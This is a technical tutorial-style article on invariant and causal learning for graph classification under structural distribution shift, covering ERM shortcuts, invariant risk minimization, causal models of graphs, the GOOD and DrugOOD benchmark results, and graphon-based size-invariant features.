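# Invariant and causal learning for graph classification under structural distribution shift

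## Graph classifiers, distribution shift and invariance

Graph classification is the task of predicting one label for a whole graph, which is a set of nodes joined by edges. A molecule, for example, is a graph with atoms for nodes and chemical bonds for edges, and its label might be whether it blocks a virus. The usual classifier is a graph neural network (GNN). GNNs are usually trained on the assumption that later graphs will come from the same distribution as the training graphs, with the same kinds of graph and the same labels in the same proportions. This assumption often fails, as when a drug company trains a classifier on compounds it has already tested and then wants predictions about compounds with a different skeleton. Invariant (or causal) learning methods address this problem by trying to make the classifier depend only on features or subgraphs whose relation to the label stays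 the same when other things about the graphs change.

### From a molecule to a label

The dataset ogbg-molhiv is a standard test case. *Open Graph Benchmark* (Hu, Fey and colleagues, 2020) adapted it from an earlier molecular collection. It contains 41,127 molecules, each labeled by whether it inhibits HIV replication. The molecules have an average of 25.5 atoms and 27.5 bonds (*Can Graph Neural Networks Count Substructures?*, 2020). Each atom $v$ has a feature vector $x_v$ of nine numbers, including its atomic number, its formal charge and whether it is in a ring. Each bond between atoms $v$ and $u$ has a feature vector $e_{vu}$ of three numbers, including the bond type.

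A GNN turns this into a prediction in two phases, which Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, set out as a common framework for at least eight earlier models. The first phase is message passing. Each atom starts with a hidden vector $h_v^0$ built from its features, and at every step $t$ it collects messages from its neighbours $N(v)$ and updates itself:

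$$h_v^{t+1} = U_t\Big(h_v^t, \; \sum_{u \in N(v)} M_t(h_v^t, h_u^t, e_{vu})\Big)$$

The sum adds up one message from each neighbour $u$. The message function $M_t$ and the update function $U_t$ are differentiable, with parameters learned in training. If a carbon atom is bonded to an oxygen and two other carbons, its vector after one step reflects those three atoms and the bonds to them. After two steps, it also reflects the atoms they are bonded to. In general, $k$ steps capture the structure within $k$ hops of the node (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2018, *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*).

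The second phase, readout, combines the final node vectors into one output for the graph, $\hat{y} = R(\{h_v^T \mid v \in G\})$, where $T$ is the number of steps. Since the numbering of the atoms is arbitrary, $R$ has to return the same result for any ordering of the nodes. Sums, means and maximums all do this, but Xu and colleagues showed that a sum can preserve how many nodes of each kind there are, a mean only their proportions, and a maximum only which kinds occur. A sum also grows with the graph, which becomes a problem when test graphs are larger than training graphs. For ogbg-molhiv, Hu and colleagues ran five rounds of message passing, averaged the atom vectors into one vector of 300 numbers, and applied a linear classifier.

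### Ordinary training and the shortcuts it finds

Training means choosing the network's parameters. The default is empirical risk minimization (ERM): given $n$ training graphs $G_i$ with labels $Y_i$, and a loss $\ell$ that measures how wrong a prediction is, find the predictor $f$ with the lowest average loss,

$$\min_f \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(G_i), Y_i).$$

The formula has no term for where a graph came from. Minimizing it is sound if test graphs follow the training distribution. If they follow a different one, they are out-of-distribution (OOD), and a low training average does not guarantee a low test average, as Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in their survey, *Out-of-Distribution Generalization on Graphs*.

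Hu and colleagues split ogbg-molhiv by scaffold, which *BenchMake* (2025) describes as a molecule's core ring system plus the atoms linking the rings, with the side chains removed. Their best model had a ROC-AUC of 77.07 on the structurally unfamiliar test molecules and 82.73 under a random split. ROC-AUC is the percentage chance that the model ranks a random active molecule above a random inactive one, so guessing gives 50. The difference of 5.66 points is a fair first estimate of how much the shift lowers the score, though the two splits test on different molecules and some of those may simply be harder.

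A drop like this can have more than one cause. The new molecules may contain chemistry that the model never saw, or the model may have relied on a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on test data from the training distribution but fails on OOD data. One of its examples is a pneumonia detector for chest X-rays that had learned to recognize the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and based its predictions largely on that hospital's pneumonia rate. Held-out scans from the same hospitals could not have exposed this, because the token predicts the label there too.

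In the graph version of this problem, each graph consists of a motif, which is a small characteristic subgraph such as a "house" (a square with a triangle on top), attached to a larger base graph such as a tree, a ladder or a wheel. The label is the type of motif, and the base is irrelevant. If 90% of the houses in the training data are attached to trees, 5% to ladders and 5% to wheels, a GNN can classify most houses correctly by detecting trees. *Discovering Invariant Rationales for Graph Neural Networks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced Spurious-Motif, a dataset of 18,000 graphs built from three motifs and three bases, to measure this effect. In the training set, each motif appears on its own assigned base with probability $b$ and on each of the other two with probability $(1-b)/2$. In the test set, motifs and bases are combined at random.

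ERM's test accuracy was 42.99% with balanced training data, 39.69% at $b = 0.5$, 38.93% at $b = 0.7$ and 33.61% at $b = 0.9$. At $b = 0.9$, a classifier that used only the base would score 90% on the training graphs and one third on the test graphs, which is almost exactly ERM's test accuracy. The shortcut therefore lowers accuracy, but Wu and colleagues also put larger bases into the test set, and most of the gap between ERM and a perfect score is already present with balanced training data, which contain no shortcut.

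The motif determines the label completely, so a rule that predicts from the motif has a lower training loss than any rule that predicts from the base, and a perfect minimizer would find it. Real training stops short of that. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) suggest in *Invariant Risk Minimization* that this happens because networks with more parameters than examples tend to settle on the simplest solution that fits, and spurious patterns are often simpler to detect than the real one.

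### Environments and worst-environment risk

Practitioners normally shuffle all their data together and split it at random before training. Arjovsky and colleagues object that shuffling destroys information about how patterns vary between data sources, and that this information could separate a stable pattern from a shortcut. They instead keep the sources apart as environments. An environment is a group of graphs collected under the same conditions, such as one laboratory assay, one scaffold or one size range. Each environment $e$ has its own distribution of graphs and labels, and a predictor's risk in $e$ is its expected loss, $R^e(f) = \mathbb{E}^e[\ell(f(G), Y)]$.

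Write $\mathcal{E}_{tr}$ for the environments in the training data and $\mathcal{E}_{all}$ for every environment that could come up, including the unseen ones. The goal is then to minimize the worst-environment risk:

$$\min_f \; \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{all}} R^e(f)$$

This standard is more demanding than the one Li and colleagues use, which is the lowest expected loss on one unknown test distribution. A predictor can do well by their definition and still fail badly in an environment other than the test one. Neither quantity can be computed from training data. *Learning Causally Invariant Representations for Out-of-Distribution Generalization on Graphs* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) starts from the known result that OOD generalization is impossible without assumptions about how the environments are related.

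Minimizing the worst risk over only the training environments will not remove a shortcut that works in all of them. Arjovsky and colleagues proved that, under standard regularity conditions, the solution is a stationary point of some weighted average of the training risks, so the method amounts to ERM with different weights on the environments.

### The invariance principle

Invariant learning instead relies on an assumption from causal inference. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, observed that the distribution of a target variable, given all of its direct causes, stays the same when an experimenter intervenes on any other variable. This no longer holds if the experimenter intervenes on the target itself, and it may not hold if one of the causes is left out. A predictor that uses exactly the direct causes of the label should therefore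 keep working when mechanisms other than the one that produces the label change.

A three-variable example from Arjovsky and colleagues illustrates the principle. The variable $X_1$ has variance $\sigma^2$, $Y$ is $X_1$ plus independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and $X_2$ is $Y$ plus independent noise of variance 1, so $X_1$ is a cause of $Y$ and $X_2$ is an effect. The two training environments have $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 20$. The best linear prediction of $Y$ from $X_1$ alone has coefficient 1 in both. The best linear prediction from both variables gives $X_2$ a coefficient of $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$, which is 0.91 in the first environment and 0.95 in the second. ERM puts most of its weight on $X_2$ because $X_2$ is a much less noisy guide to $Y$. If a new environment sets $X_2$ to one million regardless of $Y$, ERM's prediction is wrong by more than 900,000, while the prediction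 from $X_1$ is unaffected.

Predicting from $X_1$ alone gives mean squared errors of 10 and 20 in the training environments, while the best prediction from both variables has an error below 1. Requiring invariance can therefore greatly increase error, and it is a poor choice when the test data resemble the training data.

To apply the principle to graphs, researchers divide each graph $G$ into an invariant subgraph $G_c$, which determines the label, and a spurious subgraph $G_s$, whose relation to the label changes with the environment. The house is $G_c$ and the tree is $G_s$; in a molecule, $G_c$ might be a functional group, a small cluster of atoms responsible for some chemical property. Qiu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Distributional Invariance in Causal Subgraph for IRM-Free Graph Generalization*, state the usual assumption that $P_e(Y \mid G_c)$ is the same for every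 environment $e$. Whether this is plausible depends on the causal model behind the data. For example, if a second laboratory uses a looser threshold for calling a compound active, the labelling has changed and no subgraph is invariant. Qiu and colleagues also require the invariant subgraphs in the test data to lie within the range of those in the training data. A classifier cannot be expected to learn the effect of a functional group that appears in no training molecule.

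### Invariant risk minimization

Nobody hands the learner $G_c$, so a training method has to find it, or something equivalent, from the data. Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimization (IRM), which most later work either uses or reacts against. It splits the predictor into a representation $\Phi$, which maps the input to features, and a classifier $w$, which maps the features to a label:

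$$\min_{\Phi, w} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad R^e(w \circ \Phi) \le R^e(w' \circ \Phi) \;\; \text{for every } w' \text{ and every } e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}$$

Here $w \circ \Phi$ means applying $\Phi$ and then $w$, and $w'$ runs over all candidate classifiers. The first part is the training risk summed over environments. The constraint requires the same classifier $w$ to be optimal in every environment. Suppose house motifs sit on tree bases 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in another, and $\Phi$ passes on only the base. A tree is then stronger evidence for a house in the second environment, so the best classifier differs between the two and the constraint rules this $\Phi$ out. If $\Phi$ passes on only the motif, one classifier is best in both. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues,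 2021) rewrites the problem as minimizing the summed training risk over invariant predictors only, so IRM becomes ERM over a smaller set of candidates.

The constraint contains an optimization problem of its own for every environment, and that is hard to handle. The practical form, IRMv1, replaces it with a penalty:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}} \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \, \big\| \nabla_{w \mid w = 1.0} \, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\|^2 \Big]$$

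In this version, $\Phi$ outputs the prediction scores themselves, and $w$ is now a single number, fixed at 1.0, that multiplies them. The term $\nabla_{w \mid w=1.0}$ is the derivative of the risk with respect to $w$, taken at 1.0. It shows whether scaling all the scores slightly up or down would lower the loss in environment $e$. If the derivative is zero in every environment, rescaling the scores would not lower the loss in any of them. The number $\lambda \ge 0$ sets the weight of the penalty on this derivative relative to the risk, and $\lambda = 0$ gives ERM on the environment risks.

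Fixing $w$ loses little generality, because $\Phi$ can absorb any invertible change to the classifier. Leaving $w$ free would be worse, since training could drive the penalty towards zero by shrinking $\Phi$ and enlarging $w$ to match, without changing the predictions.

The penalty is still a weak test, because a $\Phi$ that outputs zero for every input satisfies it. Only the risk term rules out such a solution. The theory is also limited to linear representations, for which Arjovsky and colleagues proved that invariance across sufficiently varied training environments extends to all environments. The number of environments required grows with the dimension of the data. They looked for a nonlinear counterpart but could not prove one, so the guarantee does not cover GNNs, which are nonlinear.

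Their main experiment, Colored MNIST, used images of handwritten digits in two classes, low and high. They flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so that the digit's shape predicts the label 75% of the time. They then coloured the images so that colour matches the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment. ERM reached 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% in the test. IRM reached 70.8% and 66.9%, not far below the 73.0% test accuracy of a network given only grey images. The set-up strongly favours IRM, because colour predicts the label better than shape does in training, the strength of that correlation differs between the two training environments, and the test reverses it. In Spurious-Motif, by contrast, the real cause predicts the label better than the shortcut does, even in training.

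### Extractor and classifier

For graphs, most methods replace the representation $\Phi$ with a network that selects a subgraph. This extractor scores the input's nodes or edges and keeps the high-scoring ones as its estimate of $G_c$. A classifier then predicts the label from that subgraph alone. This design does not produce invariance by itself, because an extractor trained by ERM can select the tree as easily as the house. The methods differ mainly in what they add to the training objective to prevent this.

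The additions may not always help. Arjovsky and colleagues themselves argue that ERM is especially useful when some available predictor has zero error in every environment, because reducing training error then also favors invariance, provided the data cover many environments. *A Survey of Out-of-distribution Generalization for Graph Machine Learning* (Ma, 2024) reports that the success of invariant learning depends greatly on the variety of the environments, and that IRM applied directly to graphs often gives disappointing results. Chen and colleagues note that graph datasets usually have no environment labels. ERM doesn't need these labels and takes less computation, so each method should be judged by the kinds of shift on which it beats ERM trained on the same graphs, and by the knowledge of the environments it needs to do so.

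## Describing how the training and test graphs differ

Accuracy can fall on new graphs because their structures are unfamiliar or because shortcuts the model learned no longer predict the label. These problems need different remedies, so the work starts by describing which parts of the graphs changed, what changed them, and how those parts were related to the label.

### A causal model of graphs and labels

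A structural causal model (SCM) is a set of equations, each of which gives one variable as a function of the variables that produce it. Chen and colleagues wrote an SCM for graphs with two hidden variables. $C$ stands for whatever gives a graph its label, and $S$ for the rest of what varies between graphs. The environment $E$ affects $S$ and leaves $C$ alone. The graph then arises in three steps:

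$$G_c := f^{G_c}_{gen}(C), \qquad G_s := f^{G_s}_{gen}(S), \qquad G := f^{G}_{gen}(G_c, G_s)$$

The sign $:=$ means that the right-hand side produces the left-hand side. $C$ makes the invariant subgraph, $S$ makes the spurious subgraph, and the last function joins them. It can simply draw an edge between a house and a tree, or it can attach several spurious pieces at once. In the full version of the model, $C$ and $S$ each control both structure (degrees, size, density) and node features, so a change of environment can alter the size of the graphs, their features or both. The model doesn't fix the form of these functions, so it covers many families of graphs, including the graphon model, a random graph model that researchers use to study changes in graph size.

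The label comes from $C$ alone: $Y := f_{inv}(C)$. The remaining choice is what produces $S$, and Chen and colleagues distinguish two cases:

$$\text{fully informative:} \;\; S := f_{spu}(C, E) \qquad\qquad \text{partially informative:} \;\; S := f_{spu}(Y, E)$$

In the fully informative case, the label is independent of $S$ and $E$ given $C$. For example, suppose that one functional group ($C$) determines whether a compound blocks an enzyme. Chemists at one company ($E$) find it easiest to attach this group to one scaffold ($S$), and chemists at another company prefer a different scaffold. The scaffold then depends on both the group and the company. It predicts whether the compound blocks the enzyme only because it predicts whether the group is present, so it adds no information once the group is known.

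In a partially informative example, a laboratory tests its compounds, attaches a solubility-improving side chain to those that test active, and enters the modified compounds in its database under the original result. The side chain therefore depends on the recorded label. Assays are sometimes wrong, so some compounds without the functional group also test active and receive the side chain. This gives the side chain information about the recorded label that the functional group lacks. Chen and colleagues leave noise out of their equations for simplicity, but this case depends on it, because if $C$ determined the label exactly, $S$ could add no information in either case.

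Spurious-Motif is a fully informative case because the motif influences the choice of base. If ERM relies on the base, the reason is limited data or imperfect training. Colored MNIST is a partially informative case because Arjovsky and colleagues coloured each image according to its noisy label. ERM must therefore use the colour to reach the lowest training loss, even with more data from the same environments.

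Real data need not fit a single case. Chen and colleagues define a mixed case, with one spurious variable of each type, and warn that a method built for one type can fail badly when the other is present. They also trained GNNs on synthetic graphs in which the label was correlated with a motif, the base graph attached to it and the node features. ERM's accuracy fell sharply as the label's correlations with the base graph and node features grew stronger. Adding a change in graph size made the results vary more from run to run, even where these correlations were weak.

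### Two-piece graphs

A smaller model allows an exact calculation. In a follow-up on learning without environment labels, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023), in *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, defined two-piece graphs, a graph version of the two-bit model in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*. An environment is a pair of flip rates $(\alpha, \beta_e)$, and each graph arises as follows:

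1. Draw the label $Y$ as $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability.
2. Choose $G_c$ to match the label, for instance a house for $+1$ and a cycle for $-1$, but pick the wrong one with probability $\alpha$.
3. Choose $G_s$ in the same way, for instance a grid for $+1$ and a hexagon for $-1$, with error probability $\beta_e$.
4. Join the two pieces at random.

The rate $\alpha$ is the same in every environment, so $P(Y \mid G_c)$ is too, but $P(Y \mid G_s)$ changes because $\beta_e$ varies. Here the label produces $G_c$, whereas in the larger model $C$ produces the label. This reversal does not affect the calculation, because both directions give the same joint distribution when the two labels are equally likely and $\alpha$ is fixed.

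Take two training environments of equal size, $(0.25, 0.1)$ and $(0.25, 0.2)$. Predicting from $G_c$ is right 75% of the time in both. Predicting from $G_s$ is right 90% of the time in one and 80% in the other. ERM sees the pooled data, in which the flip rate of $G_s$ is 0.15:

| $G_c$ indicates | $G_s$ indicates | Share of training graphs | Probability that $Y = +1$ | Best prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
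| $+1$ | $+1$ | 33.75% | 94.4% | $+1$ |
| $+1$ | $-1$ | 16.25% | 34.6% | $-1$ |
| $-1$ | $+1$ | 16.25% | 65.4% | $+1$ |
| $-1$ | $-1$ | 33.75% | 5.6% | $-1$ |

When the two pieces disagree, following $G_s$ always gives the better prediction. ERM's binary prediction therefore matches $G_s$ in all four rows, and its training accuracy is 85%. In a new environment with $\beta = 0.9$, the same rule is right only 10% of the time, while a classifier that uses $G_c$ is still right 75% of the time. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* reports squared losses on this test of 0.985 for ERM, 0.375 for the invariant predictor and 0.5 for a predictor that always outputs zero.

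No classifier is more accurate than ERM's on the training distribution, and ERM's also remains more accurate than one using the stable feature in any new environment where $\beta$ is below 0.25. Whether to give up ten points of training accuracy for the stable feature depends on how far the user expects $\beta$ to move, and that change cannot be predicted from the training data.

When the invariant subgraph $G_c$ is the stronger signal, however, the spurious subgraph does not reduce ERM's accuracy in this idealized setting. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and training $\beta$ values of 0.2 and 0.25, ERM's predicted labels follow $G_c$ and stay 90% accurate even at $\beta = 0.9$. Its predicted probabilities are worse in that environment, where its loss is 0.28 and the invariant predictor's is 0.18.

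Trained networks follow this calculation only approximately. Chen, Bian and colleagues generated three-class versions in which they set the strength of each correlation, and compared ERM with an oracle, a reference model trained by ERM on randomly shuffled data. With a strength of 0.8 for $G_c$ and 0.6 for $G_s$, ERM scored 77.3% and the oracle 84.7%. Raising the strength of $G_s$ to 0.9 lowered ERM to 51.4% and left the oracle at 84.3%. With 0.7 for $G_c$ and 0.9 for $G_s$, ERM scored 42.7% and the oracle 78.4%. ERM's large losses occur where the calculation predicts them, when $G_s$ is the better predictor. But ERM trails the oracle by seven points even in the easiest case, which shows that a real GNN also picks up some of the weaker correlation.

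### Covariate and concept splits in GOOD

Two-piece graphs change the link between $G_s$ and the label. A test set can also contain structures that the training set lacked, with no misleading correlation involved. To separate these situations, Gui, Li and colleagues (2022), in *GOOD*, built a benchmark of 11 datasets, six of them for predictions about whole graphs. For each dataset they chose one or two features that they considered irrelevant to the label, such as size or scaffold, and made a version with no shift, a version with covariate shift and a version with concept shift. Their definitions are:

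$$\text{covariate shift:} \quad P^{train}(G) \ne P^{test}(G), \quad P^{train}(Y \mid G) = P^{test}(Y \mid G)$$

$$\text{concept shift:} \quad P^{train}(Y \mid G) \ne P^{test}(Y \mid G)$$

In the textbook definition, concept shift also keeps $P(G)$ fixed, but Gui and colleagues concede that their splits cannot do this. If most large training molecules are active, large training molecules contain the active functional group more often than large test molecules do, so $P(G)$ changes too. Gui and colleagues also assume that the invariant features fully determine the label. Under that assumption, $P(Y \mid G)$ for the complete graph never changes, and their concept shift is a change in $P(Y \mid \text{size})$ or $P(Y \mid \text{scaffold})$.

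A covariate split gives the training, validation and test sets different values of the chosen feature. GOOD-Motif is a descendant of Spurious-Motif that uses houses, cycles and cranes as motifs. When it is split by base, the training graphs have wheels, trees and ladders as bases, the validation graphs have stars and the test graphs have paths. The size version trains on small bases and tests on the largest. For molecules, Gui and colleagues sort the dataset by size or scaffold and cut the list into training, validation and test sets.

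A concept split allows the same values in every set but changes which labels they occur with. This is easy to do in GOOD-Motif because its graphs are synthetic. The training graphs pair houses with wheels, cycles with trees and cranes with ladders, at rates of 95% to 99%. The pairing is weak in the validation set and absent from the test set.

Researchers can't set the size and activity of a real molecule as they choose, so they make concept splits of real datasets by screening the existing graphs. Gui and colleagues assign each combination of feature value and label a probability of entering the first group of graphs, which they call a concept. They scan the whole dataset, select each graph with its assigned probability, remove the selected graphs and repeat the scan for the next concept. The last concept takes the remaining graphs. A training concept might contain most of the large inactive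 molecules and few of the large active ones, and a test concept the reverse. For regression, or for tasks with dozens of classes, they first group the labels into high and low.

Screening leaves fewer molecules for training. The version of their HIV dataset (GOOD-HIV) with a covariate shift in size has 26,169 training molecules, and the version with a concept shift has 14,454, so the two differ in training set size as well as in the type of shift. The correlation is also artificial. The molecules are real, but the researchers chose the probabilities that tie size to activity.

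Bazhenov, Kuznedelev and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Robustness and Uncertainty of Graph Models Under Structural Distributional Shifts*, observe that the two kinds of shift typically occur together in practical applications. Their paper concerns predictions about single nodes. They compute a structural property for every node, such as its importance in the network or the density of links around it, then sort the nodes by that property and hold out one end. The same approach works for whole graphs, and it lets researchers specify what differs between the training and test graphs without claiming which kind of shift results.

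### How far ERM falls

Gui and colleagues trained ERM on every split and tested it on held-out graphs from the training distribution (in-distribution) and on the shifted test graphs. The scores for GOOD-HIV are ROC-AUC and those for GOOD-Motif are accuracy, all averaged over ten runs:

| Dataset | Feature | Shift | In-distribution | OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOOD-HIV | scaffold | covariate | 82.8 | 69.6 |
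| GOOD-HIV | scaffold | concept | 84.2 | 72.3 |
| GOOD-HIV | size | covariate | 83.7 | 59.9 |
| GOOD-HIV | size | concept | 88.1 | 63.3 |
| GOOD-Motif | base | covariate | 92.6 | 68.7 |
| GOOD-Motif | base | concept | 92.0 | 81.4 |
| GOOD-Motif | size | covariate | 92.3 | 51.7 |
| GOOD-Motif | size | concept | 91.7 | 70.8 |

ERM's lowest OOD score on each dataset comes under a covariate shift in size, with a drop of 23.8 points on GOOD-HIV and 40.5 on GOOD-Motif. On GOOD-Motif, a shortcut from size to label cannot explain the drop, because Gui and colleagues matched bases to motifs at random and size carried no information about the label in training. The network handles large graphs badly, and there is no misleading correlation for a method to find by looking for correlations that vary between environments.

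The concept shift in size on GOOD-HIV lowers ERM's score by 24.8 points, slightly more than the covariate shift does, and here the cause is probably a shortcut. ERM scored 88.1 in distribution, compared with 80.9 on a random split of the same dataset, despite having far fewer training molecules, probably because size had become a useful clue to the label. The OOD score of 63.3 is also a favourable one, because the researchers picked the training checkpoint that did best on a separate set of shifted molecules. When they picked it on in-distribution molecules instead, the OOD score was 44.8, worse than guessing. An unfamiliar test set alone would push the score towards 50, so a score below 50 suggests that the classifier learned a rule that is reversed in the test set.

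Other datasets show gaps of similar size. The *DrugOOD* (2022) benchmark is built from ChEMBL, a public database of drug-discovery measurements, and contains many more molecules than GOOD-HIV. On its cleanest subset of one common activity measure, ERM's ROC-AUC fell from 92.4 to 67.5 when the test molecules differed in size, from 87.2 to 69.5 when they differed in scaffold, and from 89.6 to 72.0 when they came from other assays. On GOOD-ZINC, where models predict a number related to solubility, *A Recipe for Causal Graph Regression* (2025) reports a newer ERM run whose error rose from 0.122 to 0.233 under a covariate shift in size, but only from 0.130 to 0.141 under a concept shift.

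Harder test molecules may account for part of these gaps, as with the scaffold split of ogbg-molhiv. On GOOD-HIV, the loss under a covariate shift in size drops from 23.8 points to 20.9 when measured against the random split, so most of it remains.

### Whether size and scaffold are irrelevant

All of this assumes that a good classifier should ignore size and scaffold. Gui and colleagues state that neither should determine the label, and later work has largely adopted this view. *Unifying Invariant and Variant Features for Graph Out-of-Distribution* (2024) says the same of GOOD-HIV and, for other molecular datasets, attributes the spurious correlations in scaffold splits to selection bias in data collection. *Exploring Graph-Transformer Out-of-Distribution Generalization Abilities* (2025) gives graph size and image background as examples of spurious features.

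A feature that does not determine the label may still affect it. For example, a molecule's size does not determine whether it is active, but it may contribute if a large molecule cannot fit into the pocket of a protein. In that case, $P(Y \mid G)$ stays the same when the test molecules get larger, so the shift is still a covariate shift, but a classifier that ignores size misses a cause of the label. An extractor that keeps only a small functional group discards size, because the group does not include how many atoms surrounded it.

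Graph size correlates with the label in much of the data that researchers use. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Graph Classification Datasets in Benchmarks for Assessing GNNs* (2024) measured the correlation between simple graph properties and binary labels. For the numbers of nodes and edges, the correlation exceeded 0.2 in most datasets and was often above 0.4. It could reflect a causal relationship or an accident of how the data were collected, and we can't tell which from the correlation alone.

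There is chemical evidence for a real effect of size, but it is indirect. *Predicting Activity Cliffs for Autonomous Medicinal Chemistry* (2026) examined how much a compound's activity changes when chemists swap one attached group for another. The changes were larger on small scaffolds, and ranking positions by scaffold size alone predicted the most sensitive ones about as well as a machine-learning model with 11 features. However, chemists also make bigger swaps on smaller scaffolds, which the paper notes could account for some of the difference. The finding is also about how strongly activity responds to an edit, so it does not show that large molecules are active more or less often.

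Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *MolSC*, tested whether a functional group's effect keeps the same direction across scaffolds by comparing ChEMBL molecules with and without the group. For IC50, a measure of how much of a compound is needed to inhibit its target, the effect reversed on at least one scaffold in 58.0% of eligible cases. For the number of hydrogen-bond donors, which is close to a count of certain atoms, it reversed in 0.0%. The IC50 figure probably overstates the role of the scaffold, because the average effect was close to zero and measurements are noisy, so many reversals would occur by chance. Even so, the contrast between the two properties suggests that the stability of a group's effect depends on the label. Where a property adds up over the parts of a molecule, a group contributes the same amount on any scaffold. The results for biological activity give much less support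 to the idea that $P(Y \mid G_c)$ stays constant when the scaffolds change.

A more basic doubt is whether functional groups keep their meaning across assays, as Chen and colleagues propose. According to *DrugOOD*, different assays involve very different experiments and different target proteins, and its standard task gives the classifier no information about the target. A group that blocks one protein may do nothing to another. In that case, the meaning of "active" changes with the assay, as it did with the looser threshold in the earlier example, and no subgraph is invariant.

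A quick partial check is to fit a classifier to node count alone, separately in each training environment (here, each assay), and compare the results. If the relation between size and label changes across assays, size is unsafe to rely on. If the relation stays the same, removing size will probably reduce accuracy, although the relation could still change in a new environment.

### Three questions that decide the method

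Knowing how the shift arises can help a designer choose which features to rely on. If the test graphs form by the same rules as the training graphs and only have more nodes, the designer can work out which features stay the same and build them into the model. Such knowledge needs checking against the data. Earlier theory held that a change in graph size mainly affects local degree patterns. *Tackling Size Generalization of Graph Neural Networks on Biological Data* (2023) compared the degree distributions of real biological graphs and found no clear relation to size, so a method designed around degrees would address a shift that those data don't show.

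**Do the data come with environments?** In *DrugOOD*, the assay is recorded with each measurement, while size and scaffold are calculated from the molecule. Molecules can always be grouped by a calculated feature, but choosing one means guessing which feature is spurious. The groups may also be too small to use. The subset described above has 95,236 molecules in 1,324 assays but 34,807 scaffolds, an average of fewer than three molecules per scaffold. Chen, Bian and colleagues also require that, for every spurious subgraph $G_s$, $P(Y \mid G_s)$ differs between at least two training environments. The two-piece environments $(0.25, 0.1)$ and $(0.25, 0.2)$ satisfy this. Two environments that both had $\beta = 0.1$ would not, and comparing them would not show that $G_s$ is the unstable piece. Without environment labels, there are training distributions for which no algorithm can tell the two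 pieces apart.

**Does $G_c$ or $G_s$ predict the label better in training?** Chen and colleagues assumed in 2022 that $H(C \mid Y) \le H(S \mid Y)$, where the entropy $H$ measures the uncertainty left in a variable once the label is known. The pooled two-piece data above violate this assumption, because the uncertainty is 0.81 bits for $G_c$ and 0.61 bits for $G_s$. Some methods require $G_c$ to be the better predictor and others require $G_s$, but Chen, Bian and colleagues note that practitioners usually do not know which case they have.

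Practitioners can sometimes measure how well a suspect feature, such as the scaffold or a side chain common in the assay, predicts the label by training a classifier on that feature alone. Repeated measurements can show how many labels are wrong, which limits how well the causes of the true activity can predict the recorded label. If a quarter of the labels are wrong at random, those causes can predict the recorded label at most 75% of the time, so a model that scores 85% on held-out graphs from the training distribution must be relying partly on something other than those causes.

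## Building features that stay the same when graph size changes

*Size-Invariant Graph Representations for Graph Classification Extrapolations* (Bevilacqua, Zhou and Ribeiro, 2021) identifies which features of a broad family of random graphs stay the same when only the number of nodes changes. A classifier using these features needs no environment labels and can train on graphs that are all the same size, whereas IRM needs graphs of different sizes to compare. The method relies on a strong assumption about how graphs grow.

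### Graphons

A graphon is a function $W(x, y)$ that takes two numbers between 0 and 1 and returns the probability of an edge. The model generates a graph with $N$ nodes by drawing a random number $U_v$ between 0 and 1 for every node $v$, then connecting each pair of nodes $u$ and $v$ with probability $W(U_u, U_v)$. $U_v$ acts as the node's hidden type. If $W$ equals 0.2 everywhere, every pair has a 20% chance of an edge regardless of type, which gives an Erdős-Rényi random graph. If $W$ is 0.2 when both numbers fall in the same half of the interval and 0.1 otherwise, the result is a stochastic block model with two communities and fewer edges between them than inside them.

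Nothing in this recipe depends on $N$, so the same $W$ can generate a graph of 20 nodes or of 20,000. The causal model of Bevilacqua and colleagues makes use of that:

$$Y := h(W, Z_Y), \qquad N := \eta(E), \qquad A_{uv} := \mathbb{1}\big(Z_{uv} < W(U_u, U_v)\big), \qquad X_v := g_X\big(E, W(U_v, U_v)\big)$$

The graphon $W$ and some noise $Z_Y$ produce the label, and the environment $E$ sets the number of nodes. Nodes $u$ and $v$ share an edge ($A_{uv} = 1$) when the uniform random number $Z_{uv}$ is below $W(U_u, U_v)$, so the edge appears with probability $W(U_u, U_v)$. (The paper prints this inequality the other way round, which would make the probability $1 - W$, but its examples treat $W$ as the edge probability.) The last equation gives each node an attribute, such as a colour, which may depend on the environment. $W$ plays the role of $C$ in the more general model of Chen and colleagues,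 and size is spurious. Because $E$ does not influence $W$, each label should be equally common among small and large graphs.

If small and large graphs with the same $W$ had identical feature vectors, a classifier using those vectors would make the same errors on the large graphs as on new graphs of the training size. Raw counts change with graph size. With an edge probability of 0.2, a graph of 80 nodes has about 632 edges and a graph of 140 nodes has about 1,946, but about 20% of node pairs have an edge in both.

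### Subgraph densities

The same idea works for patterns larger than an edge. Let $F$ be a small graph with $k$ nodes. Its induced density in $G$ is the fraction of all placements of $F$'s nodes onto distinct nodes of $G$ that reproduce $F$ exactly, with edges where $F$ has edges and gaps where it has gaps:

$$t_{ind}(F, G) = \frac{ind(F, G)}{N!/(N-k)!}$$

For example, suppose a graph consists of a triangle $a, b, c$ and a fourth node $d$ attached only to $a$. A three-node pattern can be placed on this graph in $4 \cdot 3 \cdot 2 = 24$ ways. A triangle fits onto $a, b, c$ in all six orders, so its density is $6/24 = 0.25$. A three-node path fits onto $b, a, d$ and $c, a, d$, each in two directions, so its density is $4/24 \approx 0.17$. The nodes $b, c, d$ match neither pattern because $d$ has no edge to $b$ or $c$.

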